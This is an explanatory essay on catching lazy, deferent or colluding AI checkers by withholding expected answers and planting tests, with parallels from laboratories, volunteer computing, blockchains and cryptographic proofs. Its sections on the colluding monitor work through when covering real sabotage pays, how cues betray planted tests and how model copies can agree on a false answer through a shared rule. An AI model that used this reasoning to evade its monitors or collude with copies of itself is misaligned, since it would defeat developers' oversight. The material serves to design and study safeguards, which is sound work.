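# Hiding Expected Answers and Planted Tests from Untrusted AI Checkers

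## Untrusted checkers and the two things that can be hidden from them

A checker is a person, machine or AI model that confirms or rejects someone else's result. An untrusted checker is one that may be lazy, biased or dishonest, so its verdict alone is weak evidence. Laboratories, courts and auditors have long dealt with untrusted checkers, and AI developers now have to as well. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) observes that developers rely more and more on language models to supervise other language models. They often cannot be sure that the supervising model is more reliable than the one it supervises. As a precaution, whoever arranges the check can hide from the checker both which items are tests and what answer is expected.

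Workplace drug testing in US transport is an everyday example. A truck driver gives a urine sample, and the collector divides it between two bottles. One laboratory tests the first bottle. If it reports a drug, the driver can ask for a second laboratory to test the other. Under US Department of Transportation rules, the second laboratory must test for the drug that the first one confirmed and ignore the usual cutoff, the concentration below which a laboratory reports a specimen as negative. In the edition published by the US Government Printing Office (GPO, 2010), the rules require the first laboratory to send a copy of the form that identifies the drug, but nothing that identifies the driver. The second laboratory therefore knows which drug it is expected to find without knowing whose urine it is testing.

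Telling the second laboratory which drug to look for makes sense, because drugs can break down in storage and a laboratory that knows what to look for can look harder for it. But if the second laboratory doesn't find the drug, it must run further tests to try to find out why, and it may send the specimen to yet another laboratory. Because disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, a "yes" from this laboratory is somewhat weaker evidence than a "yes" from one that wasn't told which drug to look for, even if nobody is cheating.

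A similar situation arises with AI models. Suppose a developer has one model write software and asks a second model to check it. The second model receives the code and the first model's summary, which states that the code does what the customer wanted and passes all its tests. The second model returns the same verdict, but the developer cannot tell whether it examined anything. The claimant is the party whose result is being checked, which is the first laboratory in the earlier example and the model that wrote the code in this one.

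### Monitors, re-executors and the shortage of trusted checkers

An AI checker can be a monitor or a re-executor. A monitor reads another model's output and judges whether it is acceptable, as the second model does with the software. A re-executor repeats a computation or an experiment so that someone can compare the two results, roughly as the second laboratory does with the second bottle.

A developer can hide more from a re-executor than from a monitor. A re-executor needs only the inputs and the instructions, so the developer can hide the claimant's entire result. A monitor has to see the output it is judging, but the developer can still hide opinions about that output: the claimant's account of its own work, other monitors' verdicts, and any hint of the expected verdict.

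Developers usually use untrusted checkers because the trusted ones are not good enough. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes trusted models as less capable than untrusted ones. A weak monitor may fail to understand subtle sabotage by a stronger model. Developers also can't just wait for better trusted models, because the agenda predicts that as models become more capable, it will be less clear whether they deserve trust at all.

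The other obvious checkers are people, but they are slow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the company's own model training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. An automated review flagged suspicious environments, but a person then had to rule on each flag, and loopholes and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the process. In some cases, the human reviewers also dismissed flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. According to UK AISI, people may do this work badly partly because nearly everything an auditor sees is fine, and it is hard to stay attentive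 while waiting for a rare failure. The auditor may also be unfamiliar with the code.

The remaining option is to use the strong models themselves as checkers, even though they are untrusted. According to the institute, this could make high-quality auditing significantly cheaper than using human labour. A developer might then have one copy of its best model check another copy's work. The saving is real only if the checker's agreement is evidence that the work is sound.

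### Four ways for agreement to be worthless

The record of a check will read "agrees" whether the checker did its job or failed. The checker can fail in at least four ways, which have different causes.

Deference means drifting towards a known answer without any intent to deceive. For example, an analyst at the second laboratory who remembers that the form named cocaine may read a faint, ambiguous peak on a chart as cocaine. Similarly, a monitor that has read "all tests passed" might accept a doubtful line of code.

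Fabrication is reporting a check, or the result of a check, that the checker never carried out. For example, the second laboratory leaves the bottle in the refrigerator and reports a match, or a re-executor copies the claimant's number instead of running the computation. Laboratories call a similar practice falsification. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends samples to many laboratories to see how accurately they measure, and *Collusion and Falsification in PT* (Whetton, 2023) counts it as falsification when a laboratory returns another laboratory's data as its own.

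A checker colludes when it knowingly helps a claimant's bad result to pass, whether or not the two communicate. For example, if two laboratories belong to the same company, the second might confirm a reading from the first that it knows is false, to save the company a contract. Whetton uses a dictionary definition that requires people to agree to act together. That fits the laboratories well enough but is too narrow for AI models, because a monitor might recognise sabotage as the work of a copy of itself and report the code as clean without the two ever exchanging a message. UK AISI lists collusion between untrusted models as a research question, including whether models can recognise their own outputs and whether they can settle on a joint strategy without communicating.

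Correlated error occurs when the claimant and checker, without lying or skipping any work, make the same mistake because they are alike. Both laboratories might use a method that mistakes an ordinary cold remedy for an amphetamine. For AI, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. For this sort of reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against automatically treating agreement between a judge and the model it judges as independent verification.

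The categories sometimes overlap in practice. A laboratory that colludes may well fabricate its data to do so, and Whetton treats collusion and fabrication as sometimes inseparable. The distinctions are still useful because a precaution that stops a lazy checker may not stop a dishonest one, and correlated error has nothing to do with laziness or dishonesty.

### Planted tests and withheld answers

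A planted test is an item with a known correct verdict, mixed in with real work so that the checker cannot tell it apart. The organiser of a drug-testing scheme could fill a bottle with urine known to be clean, attach a form naming cocaine, and send it to the second laboratory among the genuine bottles. The correct verdict is that the drug is absent. A developer can test a monitor the same way by slipping in a program with a flaw the developer added. Researchers in AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against them, began discussing planted tests for AI monitors in 2023.

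A withheld answer is a result, either the claimant's or the expected one, that the checker cannot see until it has committed to its own. In this example, the organiser would send the genuine bottle without the form. The second laboratory would test for every drug on the list and report what it found, and only then learn what the first laboratory had reported.

The checker must fix its answer before seeing the claimant's, because a checker that can revise its answer afterward has not worked independently. Two laboratories could do this by handing sealed envelopes to a referee. Computers can use a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes an answer in advance without revealing it, and a comparator, a small trusted component that alone sees both answers and reports whether they match. Proposals for the blinded rerunning of AI computations build on parts like these. This design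 is attractive because the comparator can be very simple. Deciding whether two numbers match is much easier than computing either one, so a component too limited to do the checking may still be able to compare the answers.

Anti-doping laboratories work under both precautions, which makes the difference easy to see. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) regularly sends its accredited laboratories samples to monitor their performance. Meija and Barroso (2023), in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework*, describe two main sorts:

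- "Blind" samples, which come from the scheme's own supplier in three rounds of five a year. The laboratory knows that such a sample is a test but, as ONAD Monaco's *WADA's laboratories* explains, does not know what is in it.
- "Double-blind" samples, five a year in total, which come from the anti-doping organisations and are indistinguishable from the samples of real athletes.

A blind sample therefore withholds the expected answer but isn't a planted test, and a double-blind sample is a planted test that also withholds the answer. (In clinical research, "double-blind" instead describes a trial in which neither the patients nor the people treating them know who received which treatment.) The remaining combination is the clean bottle with the cocaine form, a planted test in which the checker sees a false expected answer.

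When laboratories can see which samples are tests, an organiser has to rely on their good behaviour. The US rules for medical laboratories, in *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, require them to run test samples with the regular workload, by the routine methods, and the same number of times as patient samples. The director and the person doing the testing must both attest that the samples went through the routine workload. These requirements are needed because a laboratory could otherwise take special care over the test samples. Planted tests make the promise unnecessary, provided that they stay hidden. A checker with good test recognition, the ability to tell planted tests from real work, can get a misleadingly high score by being scrupulous on the tests and careless or dishonest everywhere else.

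### What each measure could do in the laboratory

Withholding the answer directly addresses the cause of deference. If no form names cocaine, the analyst has no particular reason to see cocaine in a faint peak. But bottles reach the second laboratory only after a positive first result, so the analyst still expects to find something. To remove that expectation too, the organiser would have to mix in clean bottles, which would be planted tests. If the form is left in place, planted tests do not make the analyst less inclined to agree with it, but the organiser can measure that inclination by counting how often a bottle without cocaine comes back as confirmed. An obviously clean bottle will reveal little, because few analysts would report cocaine when the instrument reading clearly shows none. A borderline sample is much more informative, but it is also the kind for which the organiser is least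 sure of the correct verdict.

Withholding the expected answer forces a laboratory that fabricates results to guess, so it helps more when the answer is harder to guess. If the report is only "drug present" or "drug absent", the laboratory can write "present" every time and nearly always match, since nearly every bottle was positive the first time. If it has to name a drug from a short list, the most common drug will often match. If it has to give a concentration to three figures, a guess will almost never match. Planted tests do not depend on how hard the answer is to guess. A laboratory that confirms every bottle without opening it will also confirm the clean ones, so the organiser only needs to send enough of them.

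Both measures work less well against collusion. The first laboratory can phone the second and tell it the withheld answer. Even without a call, the second might guess what the first would have reported, and two copies of one AI model can presumably do this better than two laboratories can. Whetton describes a partial remedy for copying in proficiency tests. Organisers send different laboratories similar samples with different concentrations, so a laboratory that copies another's figure reports the wrong value for its own sample.

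Planted tests can also catch a colluding laboratory, but they have to resemble the cases in which it would collude. A laboratory that covers only for its sister company will handle everyone else's bottles honestly, so a clean bottle from a stranger would not reveal the collusion. The organiser would need to plant a false positive that appears to come from the sister company, and the sister company must not be able to tell the laboratory which bottles are its own.

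Withholding the expected answer cannot reveal correlated errors. If two laboratories use a method that confuses a cold remedy with an amphetamine, both will honestly report "amphetamine", and their agreement will look more convincing because the answer was withheld. A planted test can expose the mistake if somebody already suspects it and sends a bottle containing the cold remedy and no amphetamine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* similarly recommends calibrating the error measurements for each pair of AI judge and judged model against answers known to be correct. Neither method will find a mistake that the people who prepared the correct answers also make.

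### Why the evidence comes from many fields

These claims are about what the two measures could do. Evidence of how much they actually achieve is scattered, because people in different trades faced the problem long before there were AI models to check. UK AISI itself proposes looking to research on human insider threats, including the use of decoys and tripwires, for lessons about AI models that work against their developers.

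We can calculate how many planted tests a given level of confidence requires if we assume that the checker cannot recognise them, but mathematics cannot establish whether that assumption holds. Cryptography deals with what a checker can prove about a computation and what it can keep secret while doing so. Payment schemes that reward agreement are relevant when nobody knows the correct answer and there is therefore nothing to plant.

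Experiments on forensic examiners and comparisons of blinded with unblinded assessors in clinical trials are mainly about deference. They study trained people who may or may not know what they are expected to find, few of whom have any reason to collude. The records of working laboratories and audits are more relevant to fabrication and outright cheating. They also provide evidence on whether an organisation can keep its planted tests hidden from experienced staff year after year, a practical question that no formula can answer.

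Only experiments on AI models can show whether any of this applies to them. A developer can show one copy of a model the expected answer, withhold it from another copy, and compare their verdicts on the same item. This isn't possible with a single human examiner, who would remember the first attempt. Human examiners also don't usually check the work of an exact duplicate of themselves, so studies of people provide little evidence about cases where the claimant and checker are the same model.

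## Calculating what planted tests and withheld answers can catch

Suppose a developer sends a monitor a long series of programs to check, and a share q of them are planted tests with a known flaw. The monitor passes every flawed program, perhaps because it never reads any of them, and it cannot tell the planted ones from the rest. Each program then has a chance q of exposing the monitor. The monitor gets through n programs unexposed only if none of them is planted, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The developer therefore catches it within n programs with probability

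1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of the programs are planted and the monitor checks 60 programs, the chance that it meets at least one planted test is about 95%. If only 1% are planted, it must check about 300 programs for the same chance. In both cases the monitor meets about three planted tests on average. Planting a smaller share takes less work per program checked, but a bad monitor then handles more real programs before the developer finds out, roughly 297 instead of 57.

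Unreliable monitors usually catch some flaws. If a monitor misses each flaw with probability b, the formula still holds with qb in place of q. A monitor that misses one flaw in ten has only about a 26% chance of failing at least one test within those 60 programs, and the developer would need about 600 programs to raise that chance to 95%. A single failed test would also be weak evidence against the monitor, since a conscientious monitor misses some flaws too.

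### A checker that covers only for real flaws

A colluding monitor gains nothing by passing planted flaws, so it tries to report those and pass only the real ones, which requires telling them apart. Let p be the share of programs with a real flaw and q the share with a planted one. When the monitor finds a flaw, the odds that it is real are p to q. If one program in 10,000 has a real flaw and one in 100 has a planted one, planted flaws outnumber real ones 100 to 1, and any given flaw has about a 1% chance of being real.

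The monitor can do better if some cue helps it distinguish planted tests from real sabotage. Planted tests may be shorter than real programs, or real sabotage may have stylistic habits that the monitor recognises. If a cue is L times as common among real flaws as among planted ones, the odds that a flaw with that cue is real are L × p/q. A cue found in half of real flaws and one in every 200 planted flaws has an L of 100, which in the example above raises the chance that the flaw is real from 1% to 50%.

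Now let G be what the monitor gains by getting a real flaw through and C the penalty for passing a planted one. On average, covering pays if

L × (p/q) × G > C

With p at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 in 100, the formula gives the following:

| Strength of the cue (L) | Chance that the flaw is real | Covering pays if the gain is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cue) | 1% | 100 times the penalty |
| 10 | 9% | 10 times the penalty |
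| 100 | 50% | the penalty |
| 1,000 | 91% | a tenth of the penalty |

Planting more tests cannot make up for a strong cue. To cancel an L of 100, the developer would have to plant a hundred times as many tests, which here would make every program a test and leave the monitor no real work. Planted tests that look realistic on average are also not enough, because the monitor can choose which flaws to pass. If one real flaw in twenty has a feature that no planted test has, the monitor can pass those flaws at no risk and honestly report all the others.

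Cryptographers call a party that weighs its chances in this way a covert adversary. They traditionally designed protocols either for "semi-honest" parties, which follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or for "malicious" ones, which may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a party that is willing to cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. They describe a protocol by its deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. For the colluding monitor, this is the chance that a flaw it passes is a planted one, which is 99% without a cue and 50% with an L of 100.

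Aumann and Lindell's own protocol, which lets two parties compute something together without revealing their private data, also relies on hiding which items matter. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The other opens all but one to check them, then uses the remaining one. The preparer does not know in advance which copy will stay closed, so the other party will probably catch a single bad copy. With a similar precaution for the inputs, the deterrence factor is one half for three copies and about nine tenths for ten.

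This is a weaker guarantee than cryptographers usually give. Aumann and Lindell stress that a covert adversary may still cheat successfully, and that the protocol guarantees only a fair chance of catching it. Deterrence also depends on whether a cheater keeps its gains after being caught, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. With a deterrence factor of 90%, cheating is worthwhile on average only if the gain exceeds nine times the penalty when a caught cheater forfeits its gains, or nine tenths of the penalty when it keeps them. Planted tests are closer to the first case, which favours the tester, because a monitor gains nothing by passing a planted flaw.

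A heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that an honest party that detects cheating also receives a certificate it can publish as proof. It argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. That is plausible for a company with a reputation, but it is less clear what would deter an AI model. A developer can retrain the model or stop using it, but that only works as a penalty if the prospect affects what the model does. And if a checker has a single opportunity to cheat that is valuable enough, no feasible penalty will deter it.

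### Ringers, and how planted tests give themselves away

Keeping L close to 1 was already a practical problem around 2000, when companies and universities were splitting large computations among strangers' home computers. In a typical job, the search for an encryption key, each participant received a range of keys to try. Only one range contained the right key, so nearly everyone who did the work would report finding nothing. A participant could therefore skip the work, report finding nothing and still collect the credit. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed schemes to stop this. The best known hides precomputed answers, called "ringers", among the tasks.

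Szajda, Lawson and Owen explain in *Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations* how ringers work in a key search. The organiser has a message and its encrypted form and wants the key that connects them. It picks some random keys from the participant's range, encrypts the message with each, and adds the results to the list of encrypted texts to look for. The participant must report every key that produces anything on the list, and cannot tell which entry is the real one. If there are ten ringers and the participant tries only half of the range, its chance of finding all ten is 1 in 1,024. Varying the number of ringers in each range makes it harder for a participant to know when it is safe to stop.

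Ringers are both planted tests and withheld answers. In this job they take little work to make and participants cannot recognise them, but small changes to the job can make them impractical. Suppose the organiser has only the encrypted text and wants any key that turns it into plausible prose. To make ringers, it would need to find other keys that also produce plausible prose, and Szajda and colleagues point out that this may take more work than giving every task to two participants.

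In route planning, the problem is different because a participant may recognise an artificial target. Suppose the job is to find the shortest tour of fifty cities, and the organiser declares that any tour of length 100 must be reported. A participant that keeps finding shorter tours will realise that the number is artificial. It can then return the tours of length 100 to pass the test and withhold the better ones. Szajda and colleagues suggest running a small share of the tasks twice and using the best genuine results as ringers for the rest. By their calculation, the first 2% of tasks is virtually certain to contain at least 100 of the best 10,000 tours. The instructions can still reveal the ringers if they list the exact lengths, while asking for the ten best tours may exclude them. Asking for every tour below some cutoff avoids both problems, though the organiser may get more results than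 it wants.

Planted tests also have to stay hidden from participants who do many tasks or who compare tasks with each other. Szajda and colleagues make the first a formal requirement, but one of their suggestions seems to fail when participants compare tasks. For simulations driven by random numbers, they propose giving participants a set of starting numbers, including one whose result the organiser already knows. All participants get the same known number, so if their other numbers differ, two participants who compare lists will find it immediately.

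### Guessing a withheld answer

The more often a re-executor can guess the right answer without doing the work, the less a withheld answer protects against it. For ten yes/no verdicts that are equally likely to go either way, the chance of guessing all ten correctly is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But if 95% of the items are fine, a re-executor that always answers "fine" matches all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. It would take about 135 such verdicts to reduce that probability to 1 in 1,024.

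Every item that the claimant reports as faulty works like a planted test, so the developer would catch an "always fine" re-executor within 60 items about 95% of the time, as before. But this only works if the claimant reports faults. If it dishonestly says that its faulty work is fine, the lazy re-executor will agree with it on the items that most needed checking. Planted tests would still work because the organiser, not the claimant, supplies the correct verdict.

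The other option is to ask for a figure as well as the verdict, such as the drug concentration in the laboratory example. If a thousand values are equally likely, a guess is right only one time in a thousand.

### When both parties follow the same rule

Even when the expected answer is hidden, two copies of a model can use the input they share to agree on a false answer, however detailed that answer must be. Suppose both copies compute an average from the same data file and follow the rule "if the file mentions a certain customer, add seven to the true average". If the customer appears, both will report the same false figure to the last decimal place without communicating. Someone who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of guessing that figure. A commitment would stop either copy from changing its answer later, but both would commit to the same false answer.

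Checkers can also return matching wrong answers without conspiring. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Zhao and Lo, in *Result Verification and Trust-based Scheduling in Open Peer-to-Peer Cycle Sharing Systems*, recount that some volunteers installed unauthorised patches to make the software run faster, and that the patched software returned wrong results. These results were consistent from one computer to the next because many people had installed the patches. *A Scheduling and Certification Algorithm for Defeating Collusion in Desktop Grids* treats organised cheats and buggy or unofficial software as one threat because both produce correlated errors.

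A planted test can expose a shared rule only if the organiser thinks to include what triggers it, in this case a file that mentions the right customer. Similarly, the error of both laboratories mistaking the cold remedy for an amphetamine would show up only if a planted sample contained that remedy.

### What happens to duplicate tasks when volunteers collude

Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home gave many researchers a reason to compare these methods. Some volunteers cheated just to climb the public ranking of top contributors. Organisers usually guarded against this by giving the same task to several volunteers and accepting the majority answer, so that each volunteer acted as a re-executor for the others. They could instead spot-check volunteers by occasionally sending out a task whose answer they already knew. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* found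 that errors fall exponentially as the organiser adds more copies of a task, but that voting at least doubles the work and works poorly when there are many saboteurs. Spot-checking adds only a fraction of the original computing time, but its error rate falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the amount of work done.

Voting works well as long as volunteers' errors are independent. Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues (2009), in *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms*, studied volunteers who contact one another and cheat only when they know they hold a majority on a task. These volunteers never lose a vote, and they leave few traces. Knowing when they hold a majority gives them an excellent cue, in the sense used above.

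Their formulas show how much this matters. Suppose 3.5% of volunteers are saboteurs, each tries to sabotage about 3.35% of its tasks, and a result is accepted when two out of three match. If the saboteurs act independently, about 4 wrong results in a million are accepted, even on the pessimistic assumption that all wrong answers match. This rises to about 240 in a million if they collude, and about 3,600 if they cheat whenever they hold a majority.

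Zhao and Lo compared voting with hidden "quiz" tasks, mixed with real ones in the same package. The organiser accepts the package only if every quiz answer is correct. In their analysis, voting was slightly better when cheats acted alone, and quizzes were much better when they colluded. Other cheats cannot help a computer pass a quiz in this model, because the organiser does not compare its answer with theirs. Suppose 30% of the computers are malicious and falsify half of their results. By Zhao and Lo's formulas, a majority vote of three is right about 94% of the time if the cheats collude. A package of two real tasks and four quizzes gives about 99%, but requires about three extra computations for each accepted task, compared with two for voting.

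These figures assume that a computer cannot recognise a quiz and that the organiser can produce quizzes with little computation. Zhao and Lo regard the second as an open problem, since the most obvious way to make a quiz is for the organiser to run a real task itself. Real errors are also less regular than the formulas assume. Silaghi and colleagues cite measurements by Kondo and colleagues, who found that 35% of the computers in a volunteer project returned at least one error, and that a tenth of those computers produced more than 70% of the errors. The errors were also spread unevenly over time, so passing earlier spot checks was less informative about later work.

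Silaghi and colleagues proposed a way to make voting more resistant to collusion. The organiser waits until it has many results, identifies the volunteers who make mistakes on their own, and then looks for groups that repeatedly outvote volunteers who seem reliable. The method worked well in simulations, but only when most volunteers were honest and the colluders did not know about it. They also describe a game-theoretic study of paid volunteers, in which Yurkewych and colleagues found that duplicate tasks can replace audits entirely if collusion is impossible. If volunteers can collude, the organiser has to keep auditing some results and impose high penalties.

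### The verifier's dilemma and Truebit's forced errors

So far there has been an organiser who wants the checking done and can pay for it. A blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together, has none. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem on the Ethereum blockchain, where computers called miners earn money by winning a race to add the next block of transactions. Miners are also supposed to check everyone else's transactions, but nobody pays them for this, and a miner that stops to check a long computation falls behind in the race. If it doesn't check, it may build on an invalid block and lose its reward anyway. This is the verifier's dilemma. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame it for an incident in July 2015 that temporarily derailed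 the Bitcoin network.

A bounty for finding errors does not solve the problem, because checking never pays if errors never occur. Landis (2023) analysed this in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* for services that post the results of blockchain transactions and treat them as correct unless somebody objects in time. In one example, the claimant and the checker each put down a deposit. A successful fraud is worth 24 deposits, checking costs 1/24 of a deposit, and a checker that catches a fraud receives half of the claimant's deposit. If the claimant never cheats, the checker saves money by not looking, but cheating becomes very profitable once the checker never looks.

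With these payoffs, neither side gains by changing its behavior when the checker skips one check in 25 and the claimant cheats one time in 12. The paper gives a figure of about 70% for how often the claimant is honest, but its calculation only sets the checker's average payoff to zero, which does not make checking and skipping equally good for the checker. The bounties come entirely from real fraud, so the checker will stop checking unless some fraud continues.

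Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, replaces the fraud with planted errors. About once in every thousand tasks, the system forces the claimant to submit a wrong answer, and a checker that spots it wins a jackpot. Suppose a check costs $1 and real errors occur once in a million tasks. A $1,500 bounty for real errors is worth less than a cent per check, so nobody will check. With forced errors once in a thousand tasks, the same $1,500 is worth $1.50 per check, a profit of 50 cents even if claimants make no real errors. The earlier design by Jain and colleagues assumed that at least one participant would be diligent enough to check. Teutsch and Reitwießner think this is unrealistic in a large public system, and rely only on checkers wanting to make money.

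The checkers must not know which errors are forced. In Truebit, the claimant commits to both a right answer and a wrong one, and a random draw then decides which it must submit. The draw combines a secret number the claimant has already chosen with one the blockchain generates afterwards, so the claimant cannot choose the outcome and the checkers cannot see it until the deadline for objections has passed. Participants also put down deposits, partly to stop them from guessing the answers to yes/no tasks.

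People who studied the design found several ways around it, which Teutsch and Reitwießner list together with their patches:

- Zack Lawrence noticed that a claimant could publish its secret number early. The checkers would then see that no error was forced and stop looking, and a false answer could get through. Under the patch, the claimant loses its deposit, and half of it goes to whoever reports the leak.
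- Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that a claimant facing a forced error could prepare two wrong answers. The checkers would win the jackpot for rejecting the first and have little reason to examine its replacement. The patch makes checkers decide which of the two answers to dispute before they know which one the claimant has submitted.

The jackpot is another weak point. To keep one checker from claiming most of it by objecting under many names, the total payout halves with each additional objection. In the example above, two checkers would share $750, and each would earn an average of 37.5 cents for a check that costs $1. An attacker could object to a forced error a hundred times, making the jackpot almost worthless and driving honest checkers away. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers choose their tasks at random. They calculate that if the fees support six checkers per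 task and the attacker controls at most a sixth of the deposits, someone will catch a false answer more than 99% of the time. But they estimate that the person who wants a task done would have to pay an extra 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself in fees.

As an alternative, Landis considers having a trusted program check a random share of the results, but fraud would remain profitable unless that share were greater than G/(G + C), where G is now the gain from fraud and C the lost deposit. If a fraud is worth 24 deposits, the program must check more than 96% of the results, which saves almost nothing. Another option is to plant errors, but if only the computers of the foundation behind the blockchain make them, the checkers may examine those computers' results and ignore everyone else's. Landis also suggests hiding rewards, or "Easter eggs", that a checker can find only by searching properly,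 so that it earns something even when every result is honest. But finding an Easter egg only proves that the checker looked, and a colluding checker could collect the reward and keep quiet about a real fraud.

Forced errors do have theoretical support, however. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) models blockchain committees in which some members are honest, some are selfish and some are faulty or hostile. Under the standard rules, the selfish members skip their checks. Fines make honest checking stable as long as the numbers of selfish and faulty members change only slightly. Adding forced errors to the fines makes it stable for any numbers below set thresholds.

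Reitwießner later helped design a version of Truebit without planted errors. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) objected that the jackpots made a checker's income too hard to predict. In their version, two or more randomly chosen participants compute every task, each fixes its answer before seeing the others', and they share a steady fee. An attacker who controls a sixth of the accounts has at most a 2.8% chance of filling both places on a task, and less than a 0.5% chance of filling all three if there are three. To discourage copying, each participant must also submit a record of the computation that incorporates a personal secret. A participant who wants someone else to produce this record must share the secret, which the helper can then use to claim half of the participant's deposit.

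Koch and Reitwießner concede that groups of participants might still share their work, and that such groups could be more dangerous than in the original Truebit because fewer outsiders would be checking. They count on betrayal to break up openly dishonest groups, since if everyone assigned to a task agrees on a false answer, each member can profit by objecting from an anonymous second account and collecting part of the others' deposits. But Reynouard and colleagues point out that a group that works together repeatedly can exclude a member who betrays it, and that member may lose more in future income than the reward is worth. Anonymity helps only if the others cannot work out who objected, and when only two participants shared the task, the one who didn't object will have an obvious suspect.

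## Cryptographic proofs and the blinded rerunning of computations

Paying checkers to betray one another works only if money motivates them, but cryptographers have a method that works regardless of the checkers' motives. It relies on questioning two checkers separately, so that neither can fit its answers to the other's.

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced a model in which two "provers" try to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The provers may have unlimited computing power and may lie. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions begin. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that, for any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, two such provers can convince the verifier that a solution exists without revealing anything about the solution. With a single prover, cryptographers could do this only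 by assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Preventing the two provers from communicating made that assumption unnecessary.

### The clause-and-variable game

A simple game shows where the guarantee comes from. It belongs to a family that O'Donnell and Chen (2005) cover in their lecture notes *Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game*. The provers have a logic formula, which is a list of three-variable clauses such as "x or y or not z". They claim that some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

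In each round, the verifier sends a random clause to the first prover, which replies with values for the clause's three variables. The verifier sends only one of those variables, chosen at random, to the second prover, which replies with a value for it. The provers pass if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and both provers give the same value for the shared variable.

Suppose the formula has only the variables x, y and z, and contains all eight versions of the clause "x or y or z" with "not" in front of some, all or none of the variables. Any choice of values breaks exactly one clause, so the provers' claim is false. If the second prover always answers "true", the broken clause is "not x or not y or not z". The verifier picks this clause one time in eight. To satisfy it, the first prover must make at least one variable false, say x. The verifier sends x to the second prover one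 time in three, and the two answers then conflict. The verifier catches the provers with probability 1/24 per round, or nearly 99% over 100 rounds.

The same reasoning works for any formula. The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so its answers amount to one fixed assignment of values. If no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − e of the clauses, the second prover's assignment violates at least a fraction e of them. On a violated clause, the first prover must either fail to satisfy it or contradict the second prover on at least one of the three variables. The verifier therefore catches them with probability at least e/3 per round. Random answers don't help the provers, because a random strategy is an average of fixed ones.

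This works only if neither prover knows the other's question. If the second prover learns which clause the first one received, the two can prepare a separate set of values for every clause and never conflict. Likewise, if the first prover learns that the second was asked about x, it can give the agreed value for x and change one of the other two variables to satisfy the clause. In both cases, the chance of catching them drops from at least e/3 to zero.

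Two copies of a model can defeat an ordinary rerun by following a secret shared rule, but the rule doesn't help them in this game, because the provers receive different questions and the verifier can check the clause for itself. However, someone first has to express the claim in a form where any lie must produce contradictions. This is possible for a computation with exact steps, though it can take a lot of computation.

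### Settling a dispute with one honest machine

An approach that takes less computation is to have several untrusted machines do the same job and investigate only if they disagree. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum called this refereed delegation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and adapts it to machine learning.

Suppose two machines run a program of a million steps and report different results. The referee, which may be far too weak to run the program, asks each machine for a fingerprint of its memory at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the machines first diverged in the second half. If they differ, the machines diverged in the first half. After about 20 such questions, the referee has found a single step that both machines started in the same state but finished in different states. The referee runs that step to see which machine got it wrong.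 The client therefore gets the right result if at least one machine is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most of the machines to be honest.

Training an AI model is harder to referee because the "memory" includes all of the model's parameters, which can fill many gigabytes. For an 8-billion-parameter model, computing one fingerprint took Arun and colleagues about 15 seconds. In Verde, the machines therefore save fingerprints at only, say, 20 points during training. In a dispute, they rerun only the interval where they diverged, saving 20 more fingerprints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. The extra work is less than 6% of the original training. The referee then finds the first operation on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication, and recomputes it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the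 model.

If every machine is dishonest and each reports a different result, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's false answer. If they all report the same false answer, the referee has no dispute to investigate. Arun and colleagues conclude that the method needs a plentiful supply of machines that are unlikely to collude or to fail together, as machines in the same data centre might. A developer who uses copies of one model to rerun computations has a similar problem.

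*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong et al., 2017) describes a scheme meant to make collusion unprofitable. A client hires two cloud companies to do the same job, and each puts down a deposit. If their results differ, a trusted party recomputes the job. A company that cheated loses its deposit, and part of it goes to the honest company, so each company can gain by betraying the other. The companies could prevent this by signing a side contract that fines a traitor. The client therefore offers another contract, which gives immunity and a reward to the first company that reports the plot. The informer can still outwardly follow the plot, so it does not break the side contract. Colluding is then no longer sensible, because each company knows that the other could be informing on it.

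The contracts assume that each company cares only about its own profit. If both have the same owner, the reward only moves money between that owner's companies, and the client keeps the rest of the forfeited deposit. Two copies of one AI model are probably more like companies with the same owner than like rival companies.

### Cankaya's blinded replay

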